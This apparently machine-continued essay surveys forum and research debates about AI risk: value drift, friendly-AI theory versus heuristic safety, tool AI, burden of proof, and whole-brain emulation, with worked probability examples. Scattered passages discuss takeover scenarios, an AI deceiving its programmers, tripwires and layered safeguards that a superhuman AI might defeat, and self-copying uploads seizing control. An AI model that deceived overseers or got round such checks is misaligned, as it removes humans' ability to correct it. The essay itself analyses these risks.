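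Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would be shocked by the modern world at first but would then see a lot of good in it. He thought most would, on reflection, come to endorse modern attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson answered that they might not forgive people today for no longer worshipping the old gods, for showing less respect for elders and family lineage, and for being more promiscuous and self-indulgent. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old attitudes had served a practical purpose, and that someone who had worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would stop once those reasons had gone. In Lantz's version, the whole disagreement depended on what an ancient Egyptian would think after long reflection, which neither man could test.

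Mowshowitz added that he would be mostly fine with a galactic civilisation that held the values of China in 2000 BC. About 160 generations have passed since then. If he is right, either human values have changed less than a random walk would suggest, or a good deal of change does little harm.

### Hanson on changed descendants

Hanson had been making a broader argument since at least 2010, when he wrote in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (Hanson, 2010) that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who behave in ways we dislike. So he agreed with the critic that values would drift. But he thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors', and he thought that trying to prevent this through world government was a greater risk.

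*AI fear is mostly fear of future* (Hanson, 2023) argues that our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody ever builds an AI. Hanson's reasons are that humans are culturally very plastic, that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates that roughly follow the rates of technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the usual speed, the 100 generations of the random walk above would fit into 50 years, and people would live to see the result. Hanson thought that older and weaker generations would then come into conflict with their successors, whether human or machine.

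He allowed that a sudden takeover by a single AI would be faster and less likely to leave obsolete humans with their property. One reader complained that he had not highlighted another difference, that all humans die in the takeover scenario. This is a serious omission, because people who disapprove of their descendants' morals can still live alongside them.

Other people raised similar objections to Hanson's 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon. One said that calling a computer virus our "child" would give nobody a reason to treat it like one, so Hanson needed to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Another observed that generations of humans have disagreed about which god to worship and which enemies to kill, but have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents. A third said the comparison did make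 sense for emulations, because their makers would not have to work out how to give them human values. This supports the 2010 essay's argument, because a society of emulations would start out human and its drift would be closer to what Hanson described, while a badly designed AI could be wholly alien from the start.

### Whose values set the measure?

The drift argument measures loss by the original preference, but a civilisation could choose a different measure. It could judge the future by the values its members hold now, the values they would hold on reflection, or the values of whoever is alive then.

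Nearly every change in a person's values is a loss when judged by the values they hold now. Someone who thinks that animals do not matter would have to regard later becoming vegetarian as damage, even if the change came from learning something true about animals. Carlsmith took this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If value is fragile, and a book or a love affair can slightly alter a person's values, then people cannot trust even their later selves, and the only safe dictator is oneself at this exact moment.

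Judging by the successors' values has the opposite fault, because almost any outcome would pass. An AI that wants only paperclips would approve of a universe of paperclips. Our descendants' contentment with their own values is therefore weak evidence that things have gone well. Our contentment with our own values is likewise weak evidence that the past went well. When Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, Yudkowsky replied that people use human values to judge the evolutionary path that produced them, so of course it looks fortunate.

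Both the critic and Yudkowsky chose values on reflection as their measure. Yudkowsky argued that a change can be an improvement only by some criterion, and that the criterion for improving human morals exists only in human brains. This allows for moral progress. People can abandon slavery or take up vegetarianism if the change fits their deeper standards, and he would object only to changes that conflict with those standards. This measure is the most attractive of the three, and it explains why he could welcome a very strange future.

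Nobody knows what people would value on reflection, or whether they would agree. The claim that they would is, according to Carlsmith, a strong, convenient and so far undefended empirical hypothesis. He wrote that some of his friends were content with repeated bliss or with perfect experiences inside a machine, both futures that Yudkowsky had called worthless. If these friends kept their views on reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards an AI that wants paperclips.

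In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson also raised the problem of how broadly to define a value. A person who loves a particular song might not mind if it disappeared, as long as people still loved hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared, as long as people still loved music. They might even accept music disappearing if people enjoyed something else that was complex and expressive. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop. How far values have drifted depends on this choice, since the same change can be a total loss to someone who values the song and no loss to someone who values art in general.

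### Human history without AI

None of the critic's premises mentions AI. If they are true, human civilisation was losing value by its ancestors' standards long before computers existed, and would continue to do so even if nobody built another one. Brain emulation might speed up this loss but would not be its cause.

The critic accepted this, and thought value was slipping away slowly but inevitably and would stop only when some agency fixed its preference. Ordinary history was therefore one more reason to build a friendly AI. The essayist, by contrast, thought that letting preferences evolve without an overseer had worked tolerably so far, and was not persuaded that a system with unchangeable preferences at its core would be better.

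The critic's remedy could make a mistake permanent. Suppose a team tries to fix human preference permanently, but its specification is slightly wrong, by five units. If small disturbances continue as before and each step pulls preference a tenth of the way towards the wrong point, preference will settle at a typical distance of about 5.5 units from the original and never improve. An uncontrolled random walk takes about 30 steps, or 750 years of human generations, to get that far. Over a million years, the fixed preference still stays much closer to the original than the random walk does, but people who expected to learn more in the next few centuries might prefer to wait before fixing anything.

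Hanson objected to the remedy because enforcing it would require either that every team building AI agree on good values or that the first team to succeed stop all the others. In the 2012 comment he called people who want to use detailed control to prevent unwanted value change "value totalitarians", and compared them to political totalitarians who sacrifice economic growth to stay in power. He still thought the approach deserved a place among the possible responses. The person who republished the comment was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject Hanson's description of their position.

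Carlsmith was more troubled by how many agents the argument makes untrustworthy. It begins with AIs but soon extends to other humans, since their values also differ from one's own. He did not conclude that people should distrust everyone. In *An even deeper atheism*, he observed that humans have never shared a single set of values, and that they live together partly because no one has the power to impose theirs on everybody else. Much of the danger depends on assuming that some agent will become a dictator and pursue its values without limit. A balance of power avoids that, but Carlsmith warned that a balance among AIs that all ignored human welfare would be little comfort, so people with decent values would still need enough power to protect themselves.

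One reader of Carlsmith's essay tested the argument on population growth. Each birth adds a person with somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power over the future. If adding such people were bad in itself, each person would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, which the reader doubted. The comparison works only while the newcomers trade and cooperate with everyone else, and the reader admitted that it does not cover warlike AIs or AIs that band together against humans.

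*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives a simpler reason not to treat drift as a special objection to human-like minds. If humans can act in ways that eventually lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and if humans cannot, the future is lost either way. An emulation is about as human-like as an AI could be. Someone who rejects emulation because human values drift should therefore be almost as unwilling to leave the future to biological humans, unless they can show that emulations would drift faster or further. Faster drift is easier to show, because an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through 10,000 human generations' worth of time, or 250,000 years, in 250 calendar years.

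## How should a probably good outcome be assessed?

The March 2010 essay asked how likely each path was to end well. In January 2013, a forum post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, tried to compare two paths with numbers. The author, writing with Kaj Sotala, expected that teams using messy heuristic methods would build a human-level AI before the Singularity Institute (SI) could finish a theory of friendliness. If SI had only a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety, the author preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety.

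Multiplying the chance of finishing by the safety promised gives

theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

heuristic safety: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

So the heuristic strategy leads by 16% to 10%. The two are equal if the promised safety is really 25%, because 0.40 × 0.25 is also 0.10. The lead is uncertain because it would be easy to mistake 25% for 40% when judging a technology that nobody has built.

The author expected people at SI to say that heuristic AI had a 99% chance of ending in disaster. With 1% safety, the heuristic strategy would succeed only 0.4% of the time. But the author thought that an intuitive estimate of 99% "really means '70%'", since people are overconfident. With 30% safety, the heuristic strategy would have a 12% chance of success, slightly better than the theory-based strategy. The choice between them therefore depends on how much one discounts SI's confidence. The author supported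 the discount only with general remarks about overconfidence.

The calculation also leaves out what happens if a team fails to finish. Somebody else would presumably build an AI, and it might turn out well. If the chance that it does is b, the theory strategy has a total chance of 0.10 + 0.90b and the heuristic strategy 0.16 + 0.60b. These are equal when b is 20%, and above that the theory strategy has the better chance. If the chance of a good outcome were already 30%, safety measures that raised it to 40% would not add much.

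However, the post's wording also allows "40% safety" to mean that the measures prevent 40% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. Then the theory adds 0.10 × (1 − b) to the chance of a good outcome and the heuristic strategy adds 0.16 × (1 − b), so the heuristic strategy is better for any b below 1.

The author did not want SI to abandon the theory, and thought people could develop both in parallel. If the two efforts were independent and did not compete for resources, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24%. If dividing the same staff halved each effort's chance of finishing, the total would be under 13%, worse than the heuristic strategy alone. The author saw this problem and suggested that SI might work on the theory while the people building heuristic AIs worked on making them safe. The author conceded that if a hard takeoff was certain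 to follow soon after the first human-level AI, pursuing the theory could be right even with very little chance of success.

### Would someone content with 40% notice the danger?

Yudkowsky replied that there was "Lots of strawmanning going on here". He argued that small risks compound over many self-modifications. He also wrote that someone content with a 40% chance of success would never think about the problem in enough detail to discover that the chance of doom was close to 100%, and that only a person with a higher standard would push far enough to find the flaw. He said he had seen many people propose ideas that sounded to them 40% likely to work and that he knew "perfectly well to have a 0% chance of working".

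There is good reason to expect estimates of success to be too high, because people can overlook obstacles. A safety plan that must overcome ten obstacles, with an 80% chance at each if it has overcome the earlier ones, has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of success. Someone who has noticed only four of the obstacles will estimate 0.8^4, or about 41%. With twenty obstacles, the true figure would be about 1%. By his own account, Yudkowsky made this kind of mistake in 1997, when he planned an AI without seeing that it could kill everyone.

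But the same habit can also make estimates too low. A person convinced that heuristic safety is hopeless has little reason to work out a detailed version, so they may never find one that has a 20% chance. Yudkowsky said he had to do certain things because he had not yet thought of a way to avoid them. Failing to find a way is evidence that none exists, especially when the person has searched hard, but it does not justify an estimate of zero. The bad ideas he had seen are also weak evidence about what a competent team might find after years of work.

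Yudkowsky advised people to isolate a subproblem and ask how they could solve it and know they had solved it, instead of imagining whole plans with a 40% chance of working. This is sensible advice about research, because researchers learn things from solving subproblems that they don't learn from guessing a whole plan's chances. But it doesn't help a donor who has to decide this year which research to fund.

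He discussed probabilities again in October 2013 with Holden Karnofsky and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, in a meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He doubted that statistical testing could show even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would work. He trusted statistical guarantees when new trials came from the same distribution as earlier ones, but thought that becoming superintelligent would change an AI's situation too much for such guarantees to hold. For example, an AI might please its users because that was its only way to produce smiles. Once it could make smiling faces directly, it would no longer need happy people, even if it had passed the last 10,000 tests.

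Steinhardt thought an AI that could not cope with change would be "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". The world changes all the time, he argued, so such an AI would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs might fail early for similar reasons. Yudkowsky answered that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects bad values. This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI has to be safe in order to work, but it leaves open how often testing would catch bad values in time.

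Yudkowsky also said that anyone who could get such a system to 90% could very probably get it to 99.99999% with a little more effort. He seems to have thought that designers either understand an AI well enough to make it almost certainly safe or do not understand it and are almost certain to fail. Even so, 40% can be a reasonable estimate of the chance that a design is the safe kind. Similarly, a person who hasn't seen how a tossed coin landed should still say there is a 50% chance that it landed heads. Yudkowsky's objection works only if the person making the estimate could have learned more by studying the design more closely and chose not to.

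### Karnofsky's estimate for a carefully designed AI

Estimates for friendly AI research can be equally pessimistic. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donating to SI. He imagined that SI had built an AI it believed to be friendly, had a formal argument for its friendliness that it considered airtight, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He estimated a more than 90% chance that switching the AI on would lead to an outcome about as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause.

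Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Besides errors in the specification and the world model, he feared that the designers might formalise their values correctly and find that those values led to catastrophe. SI held that even a small error of this kind would probably be fatal. Above all, Karnofsky thought that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and this plan would risk the world on an untested theory.

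Karnofsky's estimate would greatly change the comparison in the 2013 post. If SI has a 10% chance of finishing and its AI then has less than a 10% chance of working, the theory strategy succeeds less than 1% of the time. The heuristic strategy would need only a 2.5% chance of being safe to match it. But Karnofsky and Yudkowsky each gave real reasons to doubt the other's preferred approach, and those reasons are not precise enough to justify figures as extreme as Karnofsky's 90% or Yudkowsky's 0%.

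Karnofsky proposed an alternative, which he called tool AI. Google Maps scores several routes and shows the user the best one, but it does not drive the car. Similarly, a tool AI would calculate which action best served some purpose and explain the result, whereas an agent would carry out the action. Karnofsky thought that a sufficiently capable tool might help people solve the problem of friendliness, and that it would have no reason to deceive them. He believed tools were safer than agents, but he did not estimate how likely tool AI was to end well, so readers could not compare it with his 90% figure.

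One objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power faster than their rivals. Karnofsky replied that people so reckless would probably ignore friendliness theory as well, and that security measures would be a better response. This is a fair reply to SI, but tool AI still depends on people's willingness to stop at advice, and they have strong reasons to go further. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, noted that businesses were already trying to build more autonomous, goal-directed agents because such agents might be useful and profitable. An estimate for tool AI therefore has to include the chance that its owners keep using it as a tool.

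### How could MIRI know its own chances?

Forum members asked MIRI this directly in *How does MIRI know it has a medium probability of success*. Yudkowsky answered that almost nobody else was working on the problem. One more pull on a rope makes little difference when many people are already pulling, he argued, but "this is not a well-tugged rope". If funding workshops and researchers would bring progress on an ordinary mathematics problem, he saw no reason to expect less on this one just because it was important.

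A critic accepted that there was progress but replied that MIRI was racing against people who had the easier task of building an AI that didn't need to be friendly. The critic argued that a mostly finished solution would be worth nothing if everyone died before it was completed.

Yudkowsky would not put a number on the chance of success because he did not know how to estimate it for something that looked impossible. He wrote, "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded." He had done unlikely things before, such as writing a hugely popular Harry Potter story and using it to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. Someone who judged his chances by how such projects usually turn out would have advised him not to try.

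A success would show that the plan had been possible, but its chance beforehand could have been 90% or 1%. Winning the lottery does not show that the ticket was a good investment. Another participant pointed out that overconfidence is common among both successful and failed entrepreneurs, and that successful founders often fail at their next company, though their odds are somewhat better than other people's. Yudkowsky's earlier successes are some evidence of his ability, but people who notice him because of those successes are looking at a selected case.

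Yudkowsky may have been right that a researcher works better without thinking about the odds. But as one person in the discussion observed, donors still have to choose among several ways of reducing the risk. A defender of MIRI answered that donors could compare how plausible each approach was without assigning absolute numbers. That would be fair if everyone avoided absolute numbers, but Yudkowsky had given other people's proposals a 0% chance without giving a figure for his own plan.

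Some participants tried to break MIRI's chance of making a difference into parts. One listed reasons why its effect would be much smaller than the effect of all AI risk work combined. Advanced AI might be too far away for MIRI to matter, its approach might turn out to be irrelevant, others might have done the same work later, and the research might do harm by speeding up AI. When someone called the last possibility unconvincing, another replied, "Every AGI researcher is unconvinced by that, about their own work."

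### An even comparison

To compare plans fairly, people first have to agree on how to measure outcomes. In the discussion of the 2013 post, a commenter imagined a mistake in an AI's goals that left humanity with a tenth of the value it could have had. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of the best possible future, another has a 40% chance of this much poorer one, and both otherwise end in extinction. The second plan is four times as likely to avoid extinction, but the first has the higher expected value, at 10% of the best possible future's value compared with 4%. An advocate who scores emulation by how much of the ideal it would lose, and friendly AI by whether humanity survives, biases the comparison in favor of friendly AI.

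Some outcomes may also be worse than extinction. In the October 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser wanted to know how many designs close to a friendly AI would be worse than one that turned everything into paperclips. An AI that almost understood human values might keep people alive in conditions they would hate. If a good future counts as 1, extinction as 0 and a future like that as −1, a plan with a 20% chance of a good future, a 15% chance of the hated one and a 65% chance of extinction is worth 0.05. The same plan would score 0.35 if only survival counted.

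Every estimate of a plan's success should include the chance of finishing in time, which is easy to forget for a plan one likes. In the discussion of MIRI's chances, one participant noted that someone had only recently produced a provably correct compiler for C, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. That work had exposed bugs in the standard compilers that everyone used. The world economy had also come to depend on encryption that nobody had proved secure. The participant expected AI to follow the same pattern, with practical results arriving before the theory. A brain emulation project can also fail to finish in time, so its supporters have to multiply their estimate of a good outcome by the chance of finishing.

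Doubts about an estimate should change it. A donor who thinks heuristic methods are equally likely to offer a 40% or a 1% chance of safety should use the average, 20.5%. With a 40% chance of finishing, the heuristic strategy then has about an 8% chance of success, which is lower than the theory's 10%. To prefer it, the donor would have to be at least 62% confident in the more optimistic figure. But the donor should also adjust the theory's 10% for doubt. If the true figure is equally likely to be 1%, the average is 5.5%, and the heuristic strategy is again the better choice.

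Betting is a common way to test whether people mean their estimates, but it works badly here because nobody could collect their winnings after extinction. In a 2025–26 forum discussion, a person worried about AI offered to take $1,000 upfront and repay $2,000, plus interest, in 2035 if the world was still going on normally. The other party wanted better terms, mainly because he saw about a 25% chance that he wouldn't be repaid for reasons unrelated to AI. The terms of that bet would have reflected his trust in a stranger far more than his estimate of the risk from AI.

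Waiting for more certainty could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people, or 0.7% of those now alive, die each year, and a friendly AI might be able to prevent most of those deaths. If we count only people now alive and assume the AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance that the AI kills everybody by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A twenty-year delay would need a reduction of about 14 points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

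These figures apply only if waiting postpones AI. If a cautious team stops and a careless one continues, stopping may not increase deaths from disease, but it doesn't improve safety either. The delay also has to be useful. Twenty years are worth more if researchers learn a great deal in that time than if they wait for a proof that nobody knows how to begin.

A failure that people can reverse is much less serious than one they cannot. Two plans may each have a 40% chance of working, but one may include a test that catches three quarters of the failures before the AI can do lasting harm. Out of 100 attempts, the plan with the test would produce 40 good outcomes, 45 safe cancellations and 15 disasters, while the other would produce 40 good outcomes and 60 disasters.

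Yudkowsky accepted safeguards of this kind as a fallback. In the discussion of the 2013 post, he described tripwires that would stop an AI as soon as it began looking for a way to deceive its programmers. He thought they might help people detect an unsafe approach early enough to abandon it. He called it suicidal to repair the visible problem and declare the AI back on track. In the example, people who carry on after an alarm turn many of the 45 cancellations back into disasters.

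Others wanted several layers of protection, though each could fail. A sceptic expected a superhuman AI to find one weakness that defeated them all, in which case the layers would not be independent safeguards.

### Better than the rivals, or good enough?

A plan that will probably turn out well can be judged comparatively, by whether it is better than the other available plans, or absolutely, by whether it is good enough to carry out at all. In the 2013 comparison, heuristic safety passes the comparative test, with a 16% chance of not causing a catastrophe against 10% for the alternative, but it fails the absolute test because nobody would willingly switch on an AI with those odds.

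Much of the argument under that post came from people answering different questions. The author was asking where to direct research, and a safety measure that works some of the time is better than none if other people will build heuristic AIs anyway. One commenter took Yudkowsky to be addressing whether to build an AI, and to be claiming that no combination of safeguards makes one with badly designed goals safe enough to build, though one with well-designed goals could be. The commenter found the first part of this claim plausible but was unconvinced by the second. The author's view about research and the first part of Yudkowsky's claim could both be true.

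The comparative test is fair when people must choose one of the options, or when something will happen whatever they do. A donor dividing a research budget is in this position. The absolute test is fair when people can decline every option and wait, but even then the standard should depend on what waiting is likely to bring.

Suppose a team has an AI with a 40% chance of turning out well, and twenty more years of research would raise this to 80%. If there is a 10% risk that someone else causes a catastrophe in the meantime, waiting gives a 72% chance of a good outcome (0.9 × 0.8), so the team should wait. If the risk of catastrophe is 60%, waiting gives only a 32% chance, and going ahead is better. The two choices are equal when the risk is 50%. These calculations leave out people who die during the wait, and counting them would make waiting somewhat less attractive.

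Each team may overestimate the danger from the others. If five teams all believe that their rivals are careless, all five may launch with a 40% chance of a good outcome when an agreement to wait would have given everyone a 72% chance. Anyone who justifies a risky launch by pointing to worse rivals should therefore show that stopping those rivals is harder than it looks. An absolute limit on risk, like those regulators sometimes set, has the advantage that a team cannot meet it by showing that a rival is more dangerous.

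The mistake of testing real options against a perfect one is now usually called the nirvana fallacy. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Demsetz (1969) criticised the "nirvana approach" to public policy, which presents a choice between an ideal and an imperfect existing arrangement. He preferred to compare arrangements that could actually exist. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, his target was his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow.

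Demsetz named three errors to which the nirvana approach is prone, in a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), and each has a counterpart in the argument about AI. The first is to assume that the grass is always greener elsewhere, as when someone finds a fault in brain emulation and assumes that friendly AI would do better. The second is to believe in a free lunch, which here means ignoring the years spent looking for a proof. The third is to suppose that people could be different, as in a plan that works only if every AI company in the world waits patiently for the theory.

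Rejecting emulation only because nobody can prove it friendly would clearly commit the nirvana fallacy. Yudkowsky's objection to heuristic AI did not, because he claimed that it would almost certainly fail, not merely that it was imperfect. That claim could be wrong, but one can't answer it by saying that nothing is perfect. Critics of friendly AI would commit the same fallacy if they rejected proofs because a proof might contain an error, even though every alternative was more likely to go wrong.

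An absolute test is also defensible against Demsetz's criticism when waiting is a real option. Someone who refuses to board a plane with a 60% chance of crashing is comparing it with staying at the airport, not with a perfect plane.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence does not settle a question, people often argue about who should bear the burden of proof. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), did so in a 2011 discussion with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn could not imagine humans creating systems as far above humans as humans are above insects without the world changing completely, so he said the burden of proof "shifts to those who say that SIAI's activities cannot be useful".

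A huge danger gives people a reason to look for something that reduces it, but it doesn't show that any particular organisation's work will. A rival could cite the same danger to raise money for the opposite strategy. Karnofsky rejected the idea that even an infinitesimal chance of SI being right justified supporting it, and he said that prominent people at SI seemed to reject that idea too.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) revived the dispute in November with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They had an obvious interest in the answer, having founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics said would destroy the world. They complained that the book relied on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They argued that a theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none that anyone can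 test on earlier systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an AI's friendly words are weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it produced such words. Barnett and colleagues replied that one could be equally suspicious of anybody. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that explanation isn't plausible without specific evidence.

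We know from long experience that hardly any colleagues with cookies are poisoners, but the comparison leaves out that nobody has similar experience of superintelligences. Conversations with present AIs are evidence that developers can influence how AIs behave, but people were still able to correct those systems.

Barnett and colleagues also disputed that humanity would get only one try. They saw a wide range between an AI too weak to resist control and one that could defeat everyone. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. While AIs are in this range, people can observe problems and correct them, as OpenAI had done between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Kraus similarly thought it far from certain that there would be a clean break between AIs safe enough to study and AIs too powerful to stop.

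One person answered that many arguments about future AI have to rely on logic, because the behaviour they concern may not appear until systems are very capable. If an argument shows that a future system would be dangerous, pointing out that nobody has observed the danger yet does not answer it. Another person drew a practical lesson from Yudkowsky and Soares, which was that people should stop well before the point of no return because they should not expect to know where it is.

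Both sides are partly right. A theory that has made few successful predictions cannot support near certainty, even if its logic looks good, because a long argument about unfamiliar systems can go wrong in many places. But the lack of a demonstrated path to disaster doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe, so someone can reject Yudkowsky's confidence and still think building one would be reckless.

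Kraus thought the case for doom depended on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If, for illustration, each question had a 50% chance of a bad answer, given bad answers to the earlier ones, the risk of catastrophe would be 12.5%. Each chance would have to be about 99.8% for the risk to reach the 99.5% that Yudkowsky once quoted to a journalist. Yet 12.5% is a frightening risk of extinction, and Kraus concluded that even a "small" chance was arguably too high.

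So the burden of proof should depend on what someone proposes to do. Anyone who wants to take an irreversible step that could kill everybody owes the others good evidence that it is safe, even if the case for doom is weak. Publishing a theory, or running an experiment that others can stop, should require much less evidence. Those who want to prevent the experiment then need a better reason than that it hasn't been proved safe.

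In March 2010 the author wanted more work on emulation and the critic wanted more on friendly AI, but neither was proposing to run such a system yet. Either project, if it succeeded, would eventually create minds far more powerful than present humans. The critic could fairly ask for evidence that emulations would stay friendly, but should have offered the same kind of evidence that a friendly AI team would finish in time and get its specification right.

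## How do brain emulation and gradual AI development compare?

The March 2010 essay favoured emulation partly because an upload would start with human motives, which people know a great deal about. Its author also expected emulations to improve themselves more slowly than an AI designed to do so, which would leave more time to stop one that was going wrong. Ordinary people could also grasp the danger, because they can imagine what a sociopath might do with enormous power, but very few can judge whether an AI's goals are sound.

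### A thousand uploads

The author then compared two worlds. In the first, scientists build an AI they believe is friendly, give it the best psychiatric evaluation they can, and connect it to the internet. In the second, they upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. Some of the thousand may be sociopaths or become sociopaths once they have power, but the others can restrain them.

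The arithmetic supports this if each upload's faults are independent of the others'. If each has a 1% chance of being dangerous, about ten of the thousand will be, and the chance that the dangerous ones form a majority is practically zero. A lone AI with the same 1% chance of being dangerous has nobody of comparable ability to restrain it.

However, uploads can copy themselves. Ten dangerous uploads that doubled in number every day would outnumber the other 990 within a week if the others did nothing. *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, an essay on the uses of emulation, explains why people would want to make copies. They could save an emulation at its most creative and run copies of it on many problems at once, or teach two copies of the same person by different methods and compare the results. The essay traces most of these ideas to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman, who also took part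 in the argument about emulation.

Readers of that essay disagreed about whether anyone could keep order in such a world. One expected a clan of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann to take over. Another thought that only a single dominant power could stop competing emulations from using every available computer, since inspectors would have to check what the hardware was doing. The reply was that laws need only catch enough offenders to deter the rest. That works for most crimes, but the argument is less convincing when one undetected offender might gain control of everything.

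The 2010 essay didn't discuss copying, but it conceded that a sociopathic upload might cause more suffering than an indifferent AI, because sociopaths have more interest in torturing people.

### The safer technology and the best use of money

In the discussion below the essay, Shulman wrote that people at the Future of Humanity Institute shared the Singularity Institute's preference for emulations to arrive first, but he warned that further analysis might overturn this view.

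So these researchers did not reject emulation for lacking a proof of friendliness. They preferred it to an AI designed to be easy to develop rather than safe, which would also lack a proof. The critic's view that the lack of a proof ruled out emulation was not generally shared at the two institutes.

Shulman doubted that speeding up emulation was the best use of extra effort. The safest technology available can still be a poor one to fund. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first and a 20% chance if designed AI does, but emulation has only a 2% chance of coming first. A donor who raises that 2% to 2.1% improves the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.04 percentage points. If the same money could raise designed AI's chance of going well from 20% to 20.1%, it would improve the overall chance by about 0.1 points, more than twice as much.

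Shulman did not claim to know the real figures. The theory behind a safe AI might take decades however much money is spent on it, but so might building the political influence needed to regulate emulations. He also thought that a change people can see coming is more likely to attract attention from those with little incentive to prepare for it, so people who care unusually much about the long term might achieve more by preparing for one that comes with little warning. Someone replied that these were mostly unresolved uncertainties, which did little to weaken the essay's case. That is true, but a donor who cannot resolve them has no good reason to be confident that emulation is the best thing to fund.

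Another participant preferred friendly AI research because few people worked on it, while quite a few already worked on emulation. The claim about emulation looks weak now. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields.

### Would uploads be safe with power?

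Some commenters thought human motives were the problem. One wrote that humans with power often become corrupt and that evolution has long favoured those best at gaining and exploiting power, so something designed might be safer. Another observed that even the friendliest person can be abusive on a bad day.

If power corrupts most people, the faults of a thousand uploads are no longer independent. Each might have only a 1% chance of being dangerous today but a 60% chance after years of superhuman ability, and then a majority would almost certainly be dangerous. Choosing the uploads carefully would help only if the selectors could tell who would resist being corrupted.

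The first uploads might also be an unusual group. A later forum post on emulation and fast takeoffs pointed out that early scanning will probably destroy the brain, so the volunteers may be people with a taste for risk. Uploads might then try to become more intelligent by making altered copies of themselves and keeping the best, as evolution does. Most alterations would be harmful, so this would create many psychologically broken copies, and only uploads who weren't horrified by that would be willing to do it. They might also not be very careful about preserving their values.

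The post's author recommended giving each improved generation plenty of time to learn how to prevent further damage to its values. This requires everyone with the technology to cooperate, so the author wanted either heavy regulation or a monopoly. Otherwise, as a commenter on the 2010 essay had argued, uploads that altered themselves to grow faster would replace those that did not. The author still concluded that the world would probably be safer if emulation came first. A future shaped by partly damaged human values could be far better than extinction, though the author thought that developing emulation first also made outcomes worse than extinction slightly more likely.

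A commenter in the 2010 discussion answered some of these worries well. People designing an AI will feel pressure to give up safety for speed, whereas an emulation that works at all should be fairly close to the original person, including that person's motives. The brain's tangled "spaghetti code" might also slow down self-improvement. Copying could still cause damage, and another commenter feared that a faulty neuron model would turn a normal person into a sociopath. But the range of likely results is narrower than for an AI of unknown design, so it is easier to prepare for.

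### Designed AI would still follow

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that AI would follow emulation. If human researchers can design an AI, emulated researchers can design one faster. People who get emulation first would therefore have to survive two dangerous periods instead of one.

Suppose designed AI would have a 40% chance of going well without emulations, and humanity has an 80% chance of getting through the age of emulations. Developing emulations first would then be worthwhile only if it raised designed AI's chance of going well above 50%, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

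Salamon thought they might, mainly because they would gain time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, its researchers would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety. Computers would also seem slower to them, which would make it easier to keep track of any AI programs they were testing.

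The 4,000 years would be more useful for mathematics than for experiments. A reader of *The Impact of Running People on Computers* pointed out that faster minds would wait proportionally longer, in subjective time, for the result of any practical test. The lead would also end once a rival had fast emulations.

Salamon thought that emulation might also make people more predictable. Employers could test an emulation repeatedly from the same saved state, then put it in a tightly controlled role. In principle, the tests would provide far more evidence about a mind than anyone can gather about a biological person. She accepted that moral objections might prevent this, and that a Big Brother could use the same methods to keep people's goals as he wanted them. She concluded that emulation was probably better to have than not, and that speeding it up was at least worth investigating.

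The critic had been less hopeful in March 2010, writing that uploads could help with friendly AI only by being faster or saner theorists, and that merely faster uploads might also make other dangers arrive sooner. The critic thought friendly AI theory would be just as necessary with uploads as without them.

### Could the research make matters worse?

Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these could also speed up AI modelled on the brain. Shulman had raised the same problem in 2010 and credited the point to people such as Shane Legg.

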